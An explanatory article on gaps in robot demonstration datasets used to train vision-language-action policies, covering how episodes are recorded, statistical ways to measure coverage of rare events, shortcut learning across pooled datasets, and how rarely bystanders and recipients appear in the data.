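# Coverage gaps in robot demonstration data and their consequences for safety

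## How robots learn from human demonstrations

Robot demonstration data are recordings of a person steering a robot through a task, such as putting dishes in a sink. Cameras and sensors record what is in front of the robot and how it moves. Developers then train a neural network on many hours of these recordings until it produces similar movements without the person. The trained network is called a *policy*, and it turns what the robot senses, together with an instruction, into movements. Because a policy learns mainly by copying, its behaviour depends heavily on which situations operators recorded. This affects safety when the robot works near people, since most operators record with nobody else in the workspace.

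Most general-purpose policies are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes camera images and natural-language instructions as required inputs and directly generates control commands. This excludes programs that only choose among ready-made skills. The term dates from the July 2023 model RT-2. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that developers have since produced open models that can be fine-tuned on a single consumer graphics card, and commercial models that clean homes they were never trained in.

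### One demonstration, from start to finish

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the recording procedure in detail. Thirteen institutions collected the DROID dataset over twelve months, all with the same equipment.

The operator wheels a desk into a room, perhaps a kitchen. The desk holds a laptop, two cameras on tripods, and a seven-jointed robot arm with a gripper and a third camera on its wrist. The operator aims the tripod cameras, calibrates them with a checkerboard, and types in every task they can think of for that room. The laptop then picks one of these tasks at random for each recording, so that the operator doesn't favour the easy ones.

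The operator moves the robot's gripper by moving the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset, a method called *teleoperation*. Fifteen times a second, the system records the commands that drive the arm, the camera images and the robot's state. After each attempt, the operator marks it as a success or a failure. The laptop occasionally prompts the operator to change the scene by nudging the desk, dimming the lights or taking something off the counter. After about twenty minutes, or up to a hundred attempts, the desk is moved to another location.

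Crowd workers later write up to three instructions for each recording, and the *demonstration*, or episode, enters the dataset. Episodes are short, averaging about 17 seconds in DROID (350 hours across 76,000 successful episodes).

Some selection has already happened by this point. Khazatsky and colleagues designed their protocol to prevent common mistakes, including "teleoperator in camera view". People who reuse the data select again. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a newer VLA, describes a version of DROID that keeps only successful episodes and removes the stretches where the arm is idle. This filtering makes sense if the aim is a robot that works quickly, but it would also remove moments when the arm stood still because someone was reaching across it, if the data contained any.

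### What a VLA takes in and puts out

At each step, a typical VLA for robot arms receives one or more camera images, the instruction as text, and the robot's current joint positions. Kadam and Parsa note that most of these models use only the current moment's input, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and can lead a policy to rely on the wrong cues. A person who has just stepped out of view is therefore absent from such a model's input.

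The output is usually an *action chunk*, which is several future steps predicted at once. Each step is a set of target positions for the joints or the gripper. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 steps would cover half a second. Chunks let a large model that may compute only a few times a second control an arm that needs tens of commands a second. They also slow the build-up of small errors from one step to the next. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds that robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before the model supplies a new one. The policy does not revise that part while it runs, whatever the cameras pick up.

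π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, has a fairly typical anatomy. Its largest component is a *backbone* of about four billion parameters, a vision-language model that had already learned from images and text before it met a robot. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", reads the backbone's internal activity and produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a smooth trajectory. The random start looks odd, but it has a purpose. Suppose half the operators reached round a mug on the left and half on the right. A network that learned the average of the two would drive the gripper into the mug, whereas one that samples from the range of recorded movements can commit to a side.

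### The training objective

The basic training method is *behaviour cloning*: for each recorded moment, the network should produce the action that the demonstrator took. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, an earlier model from the same company, write the objective like this:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell\right)$$

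Here $o_t$ is what the robot sensed at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of actions that the demonstrator then produced, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi$. In words: adjust the network so that, on average over the recorded examples, it gives the highest possible probability to what the demonstrator did next. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. If the network gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that example would contribute about −0.1 to the score, and at a probability of 0.01 it would contribute about −4.6. (Networks like the action expert optimise an approximation of this quantity, but the idea is the same.)

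The formula averages only over $\mathcal{D}$, so two networks that agree on every recorded example get the same score, even if one would pull back from a toddler's hand and the other would push through it. The score also measures only resemblance to the demonstrator and has no term for consequences, so a deviation that spills a drink and one that bruises a wrist can receive the same penalty.

A policy's behavior in an unrecorded situation is a by-product of fitting the recorded ones. That behavior is not arbitrary, because neural networks interpolate, often very well.

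### Stages of training

Developers usually train a VLA in stages, but they name the stages inconsistently. *Pretraining* can mean training the backbone on web images and text, or the first broad round of robot training that follows. In the robot round for π0.5, Black and colleagues mixed data from many kinds of robot with captions, questions about images and other web material. Only 2.4% of the examples came from their target, mobile robots doing housework. A second, shorter round specialised the model using successful robot episodes below a set length, along with some web and language data.

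*Fine-tuning* adapts a pretrained model to a particular robot or task, using far less data than pretraining. A researcher working with the open model OpenVLA told Michigan Public (2025) that an operator repeats the task "like 50 times or 100 times".

*Mid-training* comes in between, and the term has two meanings. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, use it for an extra round of robot training between the broad pretraining and the final task. Their round used demonstrations recorded with a second person in the workspace. With this extra round, 50 demonstrations of a new waste-sorting task beside a person worked as well as 200 without it. Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMidtrain*, use the term for an earlier step, adapting the backbone with carefully chosen images and text before any robot training begins. The meaning in *HABIT* is more useful for understanding how robots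 behave around people.

Some training recipes end with reinforcement learning, in which the robot makes its own attempts and training favours the successful ones. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a four-stage recipe of this kind. Robot learning now includes more than behaviour cloning, but the later stages still build on it.

The main thing the backbone adds to robot data seems to be knowledge of what things are. Black and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 without the web data and compared it with the full model in mock homes. Overall task success did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the version without web data was clearly worse at following instructions about kinds of object that the robot data lacked. The comparison probably understates the web's total contribution, because π0.5 starts from a backbone that had already learned from the web.

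The web images used to train a backbone presumably include many pictures of children, crutches and wheelchairs, so the backbone can identify them. But captioned photographs contain no joint angles. A robot has to learn to draw its arm back when a child is beside it from robot data, or through some generalisation that training did not directly target.

### Why the data is expensive, and who makes it

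Language models can learn from the web's large supply of text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of good, accessible text and points out that robotics has no comparable public stock of data. Text also needs no added labels, because a model can train by predicting the next word, but a video of someone pouring coffee does not record the forces or joint commands a robot would need to do the same. According to Khazatsky and colleagues, training a manipulation policy typically takes recorded observations together with recorded actions, which nobody can easily scrape from the internet.

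People have to record demonstrations in real time, and each hour of recording takes an hour of a robot's and a person's time. The hardware has become fairly cheap. *MolmoAct2* describes a two-armed recording rig for under $6,000. Labour and supervision are still expensive. The San Francisco startup Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. At that price, the roughly 10,000 hours used to train π0, the predecessor of π0.5, would have cost as much as $10 million, although its makers recorded their own data. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what operators record ends up useful for training.

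In June 2026 the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* profiled one of Encord's operators, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring coffee with a pair of robot arms. Flores steers the arms to lift the pot, fill the mug and put the pot back, then empties the mug by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times. The repetition causes "some discomfort". For variety, Flores moves the mug or changes the objects around the coffee maker. When the coffee spills, Flores deletes the attempt. "Typically, we don't want any mistakes," Flores told the paper. This rule is reasonable for teaching a robot to pour, but it leaves the robot with no demonstrations of how to deal with a spill.

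Other companies spread the work across several countries. Tutor Intelligence, near Boston, runs a hundred robots whose operators work in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) reports that local governments in China have set up dozens of training centres, and that one Shanghai startup employs hundreds of young people who spend their days wearing headsets and exoskeletons.

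Filming people as they do tasks without a robot is a cheaper way to collect data. Viola Zhou, a reporter for Rest of World, interviewed Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong province who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. Gao welcomed finally being paid for housework. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) describes thousands of factory workers who wear body cameras on the job. Many of them fear surveillance and losing their jobs. Such footage shows far more places and people than a robot laboratory does, but it doesn't include robot actions, so developers have to infer them or use the video for something else.

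### Beyond the recordings

A standard policy has no option to abstain. It returns a chunk of movements for any image and instruction, and in a simple system the robot carries them out. In π0.5, basic motor controllers follow the model's targets with no collision detection in between.

The robot's movements are often good even in new situations. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt using a robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding, and did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts with that robot. However, Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

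Song and colleagues saw both outcomes while developing *HABIT*. They taught a policy to wait for a pointing gesture, using recordings with waits of up to 30 seconds, and it learned to wait stably for as long as four minutes. In an early version of the waste-sorting task, operators paused the arm whenever a person came close, and the resulting policy frequently collided with people. The collisions stopped only after operators recorded new demonstrations in which they pulled the arm back. Both sets of recordings included a person, but the first had no example of the right response, and nothing in the policy's training objective could have supplied one.

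## What it means for a dataset to cover a situation

The first waste-sorting recordings that Song and colleagues made would have passed a simple check for whether people were present, but did not show the right response to a person. A definition of coverage therefore has to include the response as well as the scene. It also has to include where the robot will work, because no dataset contains everything and most of what a dataset lacks will never matter.

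*Coverage* is the degree to which a dataset contains the situations a robot will meet in use, together with a suitable response to each. Those situations, with the frequency of each, make up the *deployment distribution*. A *coverage gap* is a situation that occurs in deployment but that the data either lacks or shows without a suitable response. If someone has divided the robot's future work into distinct situations, a simple way to write coverage is

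$$C=\sum_{s} q(s)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,n_s\ge\tau\,\right]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the share of the robot's work in which situation $s$ occurs, $n_s$ is the number of recorded episodes that show $s$ with a suitable response, and $\tau$ is the number of such episodes that counts as enough. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A hypothetical kitchen robot works alone 90% of the time, with someone standing nearby 9% of the time, and with someone reaching across the counter 1% of the time. A dataset of thousands of recordings made in an empty kitchen would have a coverage of 0.90. If the robot moved to a care home where the shares were 40%, 45% and 15%, the same dataset's coverage would fall to 0.40.

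The score does not account for how serious each situation is. Adding recordings of people standing nearby would raise the first kitchen's score to 0.99, but the remaining 0.01 would include every moment when a hand is in the arm's path and nothing else. A list of the gaps is therefore more useful for safety than the total score.

### Size, variety, clean labels and balance

Published descriptions of robot datasets usually give their size. QT-Opt, from 2018, holds 580,000 grasping attempts, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a single task. Another thousand attempts would do very little to prepare a robot to hand someone a cup.

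Kadam and Parsa saw this problem on a small scale. The data they recorded on their own robot arm contained mostly successful scripted movements and few recoveries, and the trained models failed to correct themselves when they drifted off course. They cautiously suggest that coverage, not just the amount of data, limited the models.

Which data a policy trains on, and how often, can matter more than how much data there is. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja et al., 2024) computed how heavily to weight each part of two large robot datasets. Policies trained with these weights outperformed those trained with uniform weights by 38% on average, and policies trained on a quarter of the data, chosen the same way, performed competitively. The study measured task success, so it is evidence against judging a dataset by its size, but not direct evidence about people's safety.

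Diversity is any variety within the data, and it usually helps. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) separates it from size in a coffee-making task. One series of tests raised the number of demonstrations from 20 to 200, and another kept it at 200 but increased the random variation in the arm's path. Success rose in both. But none of the demonstrations included obstacles, so even the most varied set had no example of an arm going around one. Ye and colleagues think diversity often matters more than the number of recordings, but they warn that a wide range of tasks doesn't guarantee coverage of the physical interactions a policy will face. Many tasks in current datasets are short pick-and-place jobs with little contact.

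Label quality is also separate from coverage. Ye and colleagues pooled about 10,200 hours of robot data and ran automatic checks for sudden jumps in speed, extreme values, and disagreement between the robot's commands and its measured movements. The checks flagged 1.3% of the hours. A clean recording of an arm in an empty room would pass every check, even if the robot were later going to work among children in a nursery.

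A demographically balanced dataset can still fail to cover what people do around a robot. For example, a dataset could have a hundred participants, half of them women, with ages spread evenly from 5 to 90, and contain no reaching hands because everyone sits two metres from the robot and watches. Balance can also be the wrong target. A care-home robot mostly meets old people, so if its dataset had equal numbers in every age group, most of the recordings would show people who rarely visit.

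### Often enough, in combination, and with a response

Even a dataset that matches the population exactly can contain too few examples of uncommon cases. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, give the example of a Nikon camera feature that detected closed eyes. It classified many East Asian people's open eyes as closed, because the training data had too few East Asian faces.

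One definition of coverage comes from database research. Each item in a dataset has a set of attributes, and a *pattern* fixes some of them and leaves the rest open, for instance "person present, seated, anything else". The coverage of a pattern is the number of items that match it. The pattern counts as covered once that number reaches a threshold, and the suggested rule of thumb is about 30.

That figure comes from statistics and may not suit robots. Song and colleagues used an average of about 200 episodes to fine-tune a policy on a single task. One example is almost certainly too few for behaviour cloning, because its objective averages over the whole dataset. If an event appears in one episode out of ten thousand, a network can get it completely wrong with almost no increase in its training loss.

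A dataset can cover each part of a situation separately but miss the combination. For example, it may include many children and many reaching hands but no child who reaches. Ten factors with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations, so no one will ever record them all. They shouldn't have to, because networks can often combine parts that they learned separately. But some combinations need a response that neither part needs alone. A robot may be able to carry a pan past a wall and work beside a seated person, but carrying a hot pan past a seated person's face requires a different route.

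Asudeh and colleagues shorten the list of gaps by looking only for *maximal uncovered patterns*, which fall below the threshold although every more general version of them is covered. If "child reaching" is such a pattern, the list doesn't also need "child reaching, in poor light". The list can still grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so someone who knows the setting has to choose the attributes that matter and remove the impossible combinations.

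The definition explicitly excludes labels, which makes sense for the tables of personal records it was written for. In a robot demonstration, though, the label is the operator's action, so a definition without labels cannot distinguish an arm that pauses from one that pulls back.

In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) count responses by drawing each dataset as a map. The points are states, such as "cracker box in the large tray", and an arrow joins two points if some demonstration takes the box from one to the other. Two of their datasets for a simulated packing task contain the same four states for the cracker box, so counting states would not distinguish them. The ordinary demonstrations connect these states with three different arrows. The other dataset has seven, because a second person kept disrupting the scene and the operator had to continue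 from the new state.

The same pattern held in packing with real robots. In the 82 states that both datasets contained, Kshitiz and colleagues counted 72 arrows, or observed transitions, in the ordinary data and 121 in the disrupted data. The extra responses seem to have been useful, since policies trained on the disrupted data succeeded 69.7% of the time across twenty simulated packing tasks, against 54.7% for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. However, an arrow doesn't show that the transition was a good idea. The method was also tested on groceries, and it may need changing before it can describe how a robot arm should behave around a person's wrist.

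A recorded response is of little use for training a policy if the recording doesn't show what prompted it. Song and colleagues noticed that operators who knew the script sometimes began to reach for an object before their partner had pointed to it. The movement in these episodes was correct, but the images didn't show the cue for it. The team told operators and their partners to act only on what they had just observed, and banned any signal that the recordings didn't capture.

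### A crowd in the background

A harder case is a dataset recorded in an open-plan office. People walk past, drink coffee and talk behind the robot's table in nearly every episode, but none puts a hand into the workspace.

Judged by the number of people who appear in it, this dataset is excellent. It also covers the situation where a person is at a distance, because the right response there is to keep working, and the operators did. This coverage is useful because a policy trained without images of people might behave erratically when someone walked into view. But the situation most likely to injure someone combines a person with an obstructed path, and the dataset contains no examples of that combination or of how to respond to it.

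It is less clear whether recordings with people in the background are worse than recordings of an empty room. The operators' movements in these recordings don't depend on the people, so a network can fit the data perfectly while ignoring them, and it might then ignore a reaching hand too. But a hand beside the gripper looks very different from a colleague at the coffee machine, so learning to ignore the colleague may have little effect on how the policy reacts to the hand. Song and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they compared only recordings of people interacting with the robot and recordings of an empty workspace.

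People in the background can also become a misleading cue. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, describe a dataset from Berkeley in which human activity changed the background at the same time as the task changed. A policy trained on it could learn to choose its task partly from what was happening behind the table.

### The odds of missing something

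How likely is a dataset to miss a rare event by chance? Suppose that the event occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes and that the episodes are independent. One episode misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ episodes all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

Song and colleagues' dataset contains $n$ = 10,563 episodes. The rates in this example are invented and aren't based on who appears in that dataset. If a wheelchair user is near the robot in 1% of episodes, 5% of those people reach into the workspace, and something partly hides 10% of those who reach, then the probability that an episode includes a partly hidden wheelchair user reaching into the workspace is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 20,000.

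| Situation (invented rates) | Share of episodes | Expected number in 10,563 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user nearby | 1% | 106 | practically zero |
| ... who reaches in | 0.05% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| ... while partly hidden | 0.005% | 0.5 | 59% |

With a threshold of 30, an audit that counted wheelchair users would find about a hundred and report no gap, but the count in the second row is already below the threshold. For the third row, a dataset would need about 60,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of containing even one case, and about 600,000 to contain thirty on average. At the average length of Song and colleagues' episodes, 600,000 episodes would be roughly 9,300 hours of recording. Yet a fleet of a thousand robots that each did a hundred tasks a day would meet the event about five times a day. Dangerous events are often rare in this way, which is one reason to stage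 them.

The sum also works backwards. If an event never appears in $n$ episodes, how common could it still be? Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, sets out the standard answer. Find the rate at which a run of $n$ misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad np\approx-\ln 0.05\approx 3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, an event that never appears in $n$ episodes has a rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 10,563 episodes, the bound is about one in 3,500. The partly hidden wheelchair user is almost six times rarer than that, so it wouldn't be surprising if the dataset had no examples, and their absence would give no reason to think the event can't happen.

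Painsky gives an example from medicine. In 2006, New Zealand recorded 58 new cancers among Māori women and girls under 30. Of the 75 types of cancer that the health ministry tracked, 38 did not occur in this group that year, but that does not mean the group is immune to them.

A bound that has to hold for many unseen events at once must be looser than a bound for one. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of categories. With 100 categories and 10,563 episodes, the limit rises from 0.028% to 0.072%. Painsky derives a different bound that doesn't grow with the number of categories, which is useful when nobody knows how many there are.

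A count of zero puts an upper bound on how often an event happens only if somebody looked for the event properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If nobody annotated the videos for reaching hands, a search of the annotations will find none. The bound also applies only to the process that produced the recordings. A laboratory that keeps its door shut could record a million episodes without an intruding hand, but the very low bound this gives would apply only to laboratories with the door shut, and not to a family kitchen.

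The rule of three needs a named event. A dataset will also lack situations that nobody has thought to name, and a method from wartime codebreaking gives an estimate of their total probability. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this unseen probability is

$$\hat{M}=\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{n}$$

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the formula as a test that removes each episode from the dataset in turn and checks whether its type occurs among the others. If it doesn't, that episode would have surprised someone who had only the rest. The fraction of surprises is the number of types seen once, divided by $n$. If someone sorted the 10,563 episodes by what the person is doing and found 211 kinds of behaviour that each occurred once (another invented number), the estimate would be 2%, so about one new episode in fifty should show a kind of behaviour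 that the dataset doesn't contain.

No two robot episodes are identical, so the estimate depends on what counts as a type. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces types with distances. The estimate is then the share of data points that lie further than some chosen distance from all the others, which still depends on how distance is measured. If the measure mostly reflects the colour of the tablecloth, an episode with a hand in the way may count as close to one without. A further limit is that no estimator of the unseen probability is reliable for every possible distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes.

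### Episodes come in batches

All these formulas assume that episodes are independent or nearly so, but real episodes come in batches. In DROID, an operator could record up to a hundred attempts before moving the desk. If each batch of a hundred consisted of near copies, 10,563 episodes would be equivalent to about 106 independent ones, and the rule of three would give a limit of 2.8% instead of 0.03%.

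Episodes are also grouped by person. Suppose that only 20 people take turns as the robot's human partner, with an equal share of the episodes each, and that, as before, 1% of the population they come from uses a wheelchair. The chance that none of the 20 does is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, whereas with independent episodes the chance of recording no wheelchair user was practically zero. The expected number of cases in the table's last row is still 0.5, but the chance of having none rises from 59% to about 83%, because the cases now tend to come several at a time. These figures assume that the 20 are a random sample of the population, which project staff usually aren't.

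Worse, dependence between samples can make the Good–Turing estimate low even when the data is missing most of what could occur. Pananjady and colleagues illustrate this with a "sticky" sequence that usually repeats its last value but, with a small probability $p$ at each step, jumps to a random one of an enormous number of possibilities. Because values come in long runs, few appear exactly once, and the estimate is at most $p$ on average. With $p$ at 1%, the estimated coverage would average at least 99%, although the true unseen probability is at least three quarters.

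Their remedy is to also leave out an item's neighbours when checking whether it occurs elsewhere. For robot data, the equivalent would be to set aside a whole room, or every episode with a particular person, and check how much of that data has no match in the rest.

### Fragmentation and shortcuts

Coverage also depends on how the recordings relate to one another. A pooled dataset is *fragmented* when its sub-datasets are each narrow and have little in common. This happens easily in robotics because each laboratory records its own tasks, on its own table, from its own camera angles.

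Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a widely used pool of more than a million episodes from many institutions. Most of the 27 contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the roughly 182,000 tasks overall are shared between sub-datasets. The episodes' opening images also form separate clusters by sub-dataset, whereas the large photograph collections used to train vision models overlap heavily.

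With data like this, a policy can do well in training through *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right action but isn't what makes it right. In simulation, Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, but the policies consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The spoon task came from one sub-dataset and the can from another, so the policies had apparently relied on something other than the instruction.

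A short calculation shows why narrowness has this effect. Let $u$ be what ought to determine the action, such as the instruction, and let $v$ be something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets share no values of either, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Xing and colleagues measure how far $v$ gives away $u$ by their normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and find

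$$\bar{I}(u,v)=\frac{4}{D+4}$$

where $D$ adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of $u$ and $v$ inside both sub-datasets. With one instruction and one camera angle in each, $D$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle settles the instruction. With four equally common instructions and four angles in each, $D$ is 8 and the result falls to a third. The angle still gives away which sub-dataset an image came from, but this now leaves most of the question open.

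Overlap between the sub-datasets should help too, and Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the shared information that shrinks as overlap grows. However, their formula overstates overlap because it counts a value as shared even if it is very rare in one of the sub-datasets. If a camera angle and an instruction each make up 99% of one sub-dataset and 1% of the other, the formula counts the overlap as complete, yet the angle still predicts the instruction very well. The limit is more reliable when shared values are about equally common in both sub-datasets.

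Xing and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with a robot arm that had to move a bowl from various starting positions to a plate. They built pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and range of camera angles. Then they swapped the pairings and tested whether the policy went to the correct position or to the one it associated with the camera angle. They tried three models, including π0, which had already been trained on a large body of robot data. When the sub-datasets were narrow and widely separated, all three models relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Varying the angles more within each sub-dataset, or reducing the distance between the two ranges, made the models rely less on this shortcut and brought some successes. As the shortcut weakened, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they started doing the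 right one.

More variety didn't always help. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one of the models dropped to zero success on new pairings of task and angle. The dataset was more diverse by any simple count, but the angle alone was now enough to identify the task.

Xing and colleagues repeated the test with a real arm and two cameras. One camera recorded only demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the other only demonstrations with a snack bag, although both bags were always on the table. A π0 model fine-tuned on this data mostly chose the bag according to the camera view instead of the instruction. When asked to move each bag while using the other bag's camera, it had a success rate of 0.2. Human judges gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 means that the policy always ignores the instruction. Xing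 and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75, even though the dataset still showed each original task from only one camera. The added demonstrations seem to have taught the model that the camera angle doesn't matter. However, they also made the dataset larger, which may account for part of the gain, and the test used only about ten trials per condition.

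Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from Open X-Embodiment as a whole, and their experiments didn't involve people, but the same problem could easily arise with people. Song and colleagues recorded every episode with the same type of robot and the same arrangement of two tables. If their data were pooled with robot-only data from other laboratories, the presence of a person would coincide almost perfectly with that workspace. A policy could then learn to give way there, whether or not anyone was present, and fail to give way to a person in a kitchen. To separate the two, the pooled data would need episodes from the same workspace with nobody present, some of which Song and colleagues already recorded for comparison, and episodes with people in many other rooms.

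## Which people and places the datasets record

Developers of robot datasets usually count episodes, tasks, objects and scenes. Some also count people, mostly operators. An operator who does the job well never appears in the recording, so a dataset with five hundred operators could still contain no people for the robot to avoid.

### The main robot datasets

Khazatsky and colleagues compared DROID with twelve earlier collections, including BridgeData V2 and Open X-Embodiment, the largest of the twelve. Most of BridgeData V2 comes from a small number of scenes in a single laboratory or building.

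Some newer collections come from ordinary buildings. *Galaxea Open-World Dataset and G0 Dual-System VLA Model* (2025), from the robot maker Galaxea, describes 500 hours of recordings from homes, shops, offices and catering businesses. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), a joint project with the robot maker Unitree and the AI company Hugging Face, contains more than 500 hours of operators steering a humanoid robot through housework. The table's figures for AgiBot World come from *Humanoid Robot Training Data*, a comparison by Claru, a company that sells such data.

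| Dataset | Size | Places | Operators | Anyone else in the scene | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 1.4 million episodes | 311 scenes, pooled from many datasets | – | – | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,100 episodes, 15% of them scripted | 24 scenes | – | – | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| DROID | 76,000 successful episodes, 350 hours | 564 scenes in 52 buildings in North America, Asia and Europe | 50 | Protocol aims to keep the operator out of view | Khazatsky and colleagues |
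| AgiBot World | Over 1 million episodes | Over 100 scenes, including kitchens, living rooms and offices | – | – | Claru |
| Galaxea | 100,000 episodes, 500 hours | 50 scenes at 11 sites | Not stated | Not stated | *Galaxea Open-World Dataset and G0 Dual-System VLA Model* |
| HIW-500 | Over 500 hours | Real homes in Southeast Asia | Not stated | Not stated | BitRobot |

"Not stated" means that the developers' own description of their dataset doesn't include the information. A dash means that the row relies on someone else's comparison, which doesn't include that information.

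The numbers are less comparable than they look. Another dataset, RH20T, was reported to have 110,000 episodes, but that total counted each camera's recording separately, and Khazatsky and colleagues put the real number at 13,000. One building can also contain many scenes. In DROID, moving the robot to a different corner of the same kitchen makes a new scene, so its 564 scenes come from 52 buildings. Galaxea's 50 scenes come from 11 sites. The data could therefore reflect the habits of far fewer households or workplaces than there are scenes.

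Developers also disagree about which recording locations count as real-world settings. The Galaxea paper describes DROID, BridgeData V2 and AgiBot World as mostly recorded in controlled or artificial settings. Khazatsky and colleagues call DROID "in-the-wild", and Claru lists AgiBot World's rooms as real indoor environments. All three have their own datasets to promote, so their labels are weak evidence without a list of recording locations. AGIBOT has since released AgiBot World 2026, which covers commercial spaces and homes and replaces repetitive recording with what the company calls free-form collection.

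Even a real home may have been empty during recording. Galaxea describes its sites as places where people live and work, but that description doesn't establish who was in the room. BitRobot's list of tasks includes washing clothes, setting the table and building a children's table, but it is unclear whether any children were present. There are good reasons to keep other people away during recording. Galaxea's robot can drive at 1.5 metres a second and carry 5 kilograms, and Khazatsky and colleagues mention the safety problems of taking robots out of the laboratory. A relative who walks past may also spoil the recording, and has to consent to appearing in a public dataset.

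### Is the robot the only active agent?

Song and colleagues justify their dataset, HABIT, partly by what earlier datasets lack. They write that "the robot is the only active agent in the workspace" in Open X-Embodiment, BridgeData V2, DROID, AgiBot World, Galaxea and several others. Elsewhere they describe existing datasets as "human-absent", a stronger claim that is harder to defend.

Some datasets do record people. In Xing and colleagues' example from Berkeley, the background changed with human activity. DROID probably recorded people too, since its operators had many chances to enter the frame during 350 hours of collection in 52 buildings, despite the protocol. But people who appear incidentally are not active agents in Song and colleagues' sense, because the robot's operator did not have to respond to them.

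*Humanoid Everyday*, a dataset that Song and colleagues do not cite, is a better candidate for a counterexample. Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, point out that existing humanoid datasets often lack interaction between people and humanoids, and their own seems to include some. Physical Superintelligence Lab's *Humanoid Everyday Dataset* lists human–robot interaction among six kinds of task, with 260 tasks in total and 40 episodes of each. If twenty of the tasks involved a person (an invented number), that would be 800 episodes, which is small compared with DROID but enough to make the phrase "existing datasets" too sweeping.

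Kshitiz and colleagues' packing data is a partial exception because it includes a disruptive second person, but it was not designed to teach a robot how to move around that person.

Song and colleagues' claim about active agents is probably right for the large datasets they name. But it is a judgement about how the datasets were designed, and none of the sources in the table reports how many people appear in the footage. Galaxea's cameras may well have recorded shoppers or coworkers without anyone mentioning them.

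### Demonstrators, bystanders and recipients

People can have three roles in robot data. A *demonstrator* performs the task that the policy learns to copy. A *bystander* is near the robot but has no part in the task, like someone who reaches past it for the salt. A *recipient* is the person the robot is helping, who might take a cup from the gripper or open their mouth for a spoon.

Recording more varied demonstrators adds variety to the actions in a dataset, but it does not add variety among the bystanders and recipients, who are part of what the robot senses. Fifty more operators working in empty rooms would usefully add fifty styles of reaching for a mug, but the images would still contain no people for the robot to reach around.

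Demonstrations with bystanders can't replace demonstrations with recipients, because the robot should keep its gripper away from a bystander's hand but bring it towards a recipient's. A policy trained only on bystanders might learn to retreat from every hand and so fail to pass someone a glass, while one trained only on recipients might treat a hand reaching for the salt as a request. The same person can also change roles within seconds. A care-home resident is a recipient while taking a cup from the robot, and becomes a bystander as soon as the robot turns to wipe the table.

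Recipients are probably the hardest of the three to find in existing data. Song and colleagues discuss two earlier datasets that pair people with recorded robot actions. In one of them, HARMONIC (2022), a person steers a robot arm to assist themselves with a single task, so the demonstrator is also the recipient. The recordings show how a recipient wants the arm to move, but the robot never has to detect whether the recipient is ready, because the recipient controls the arm.

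The other dataset, LiHRA, from 2025, records people reacting to a robot that follows a script. It is meant for training systems that monitor risk. It would be poor training data for a policy, because the robot continues its script whatever the person does. HABIT itself includes handovers, but with only ten human partners in one room.

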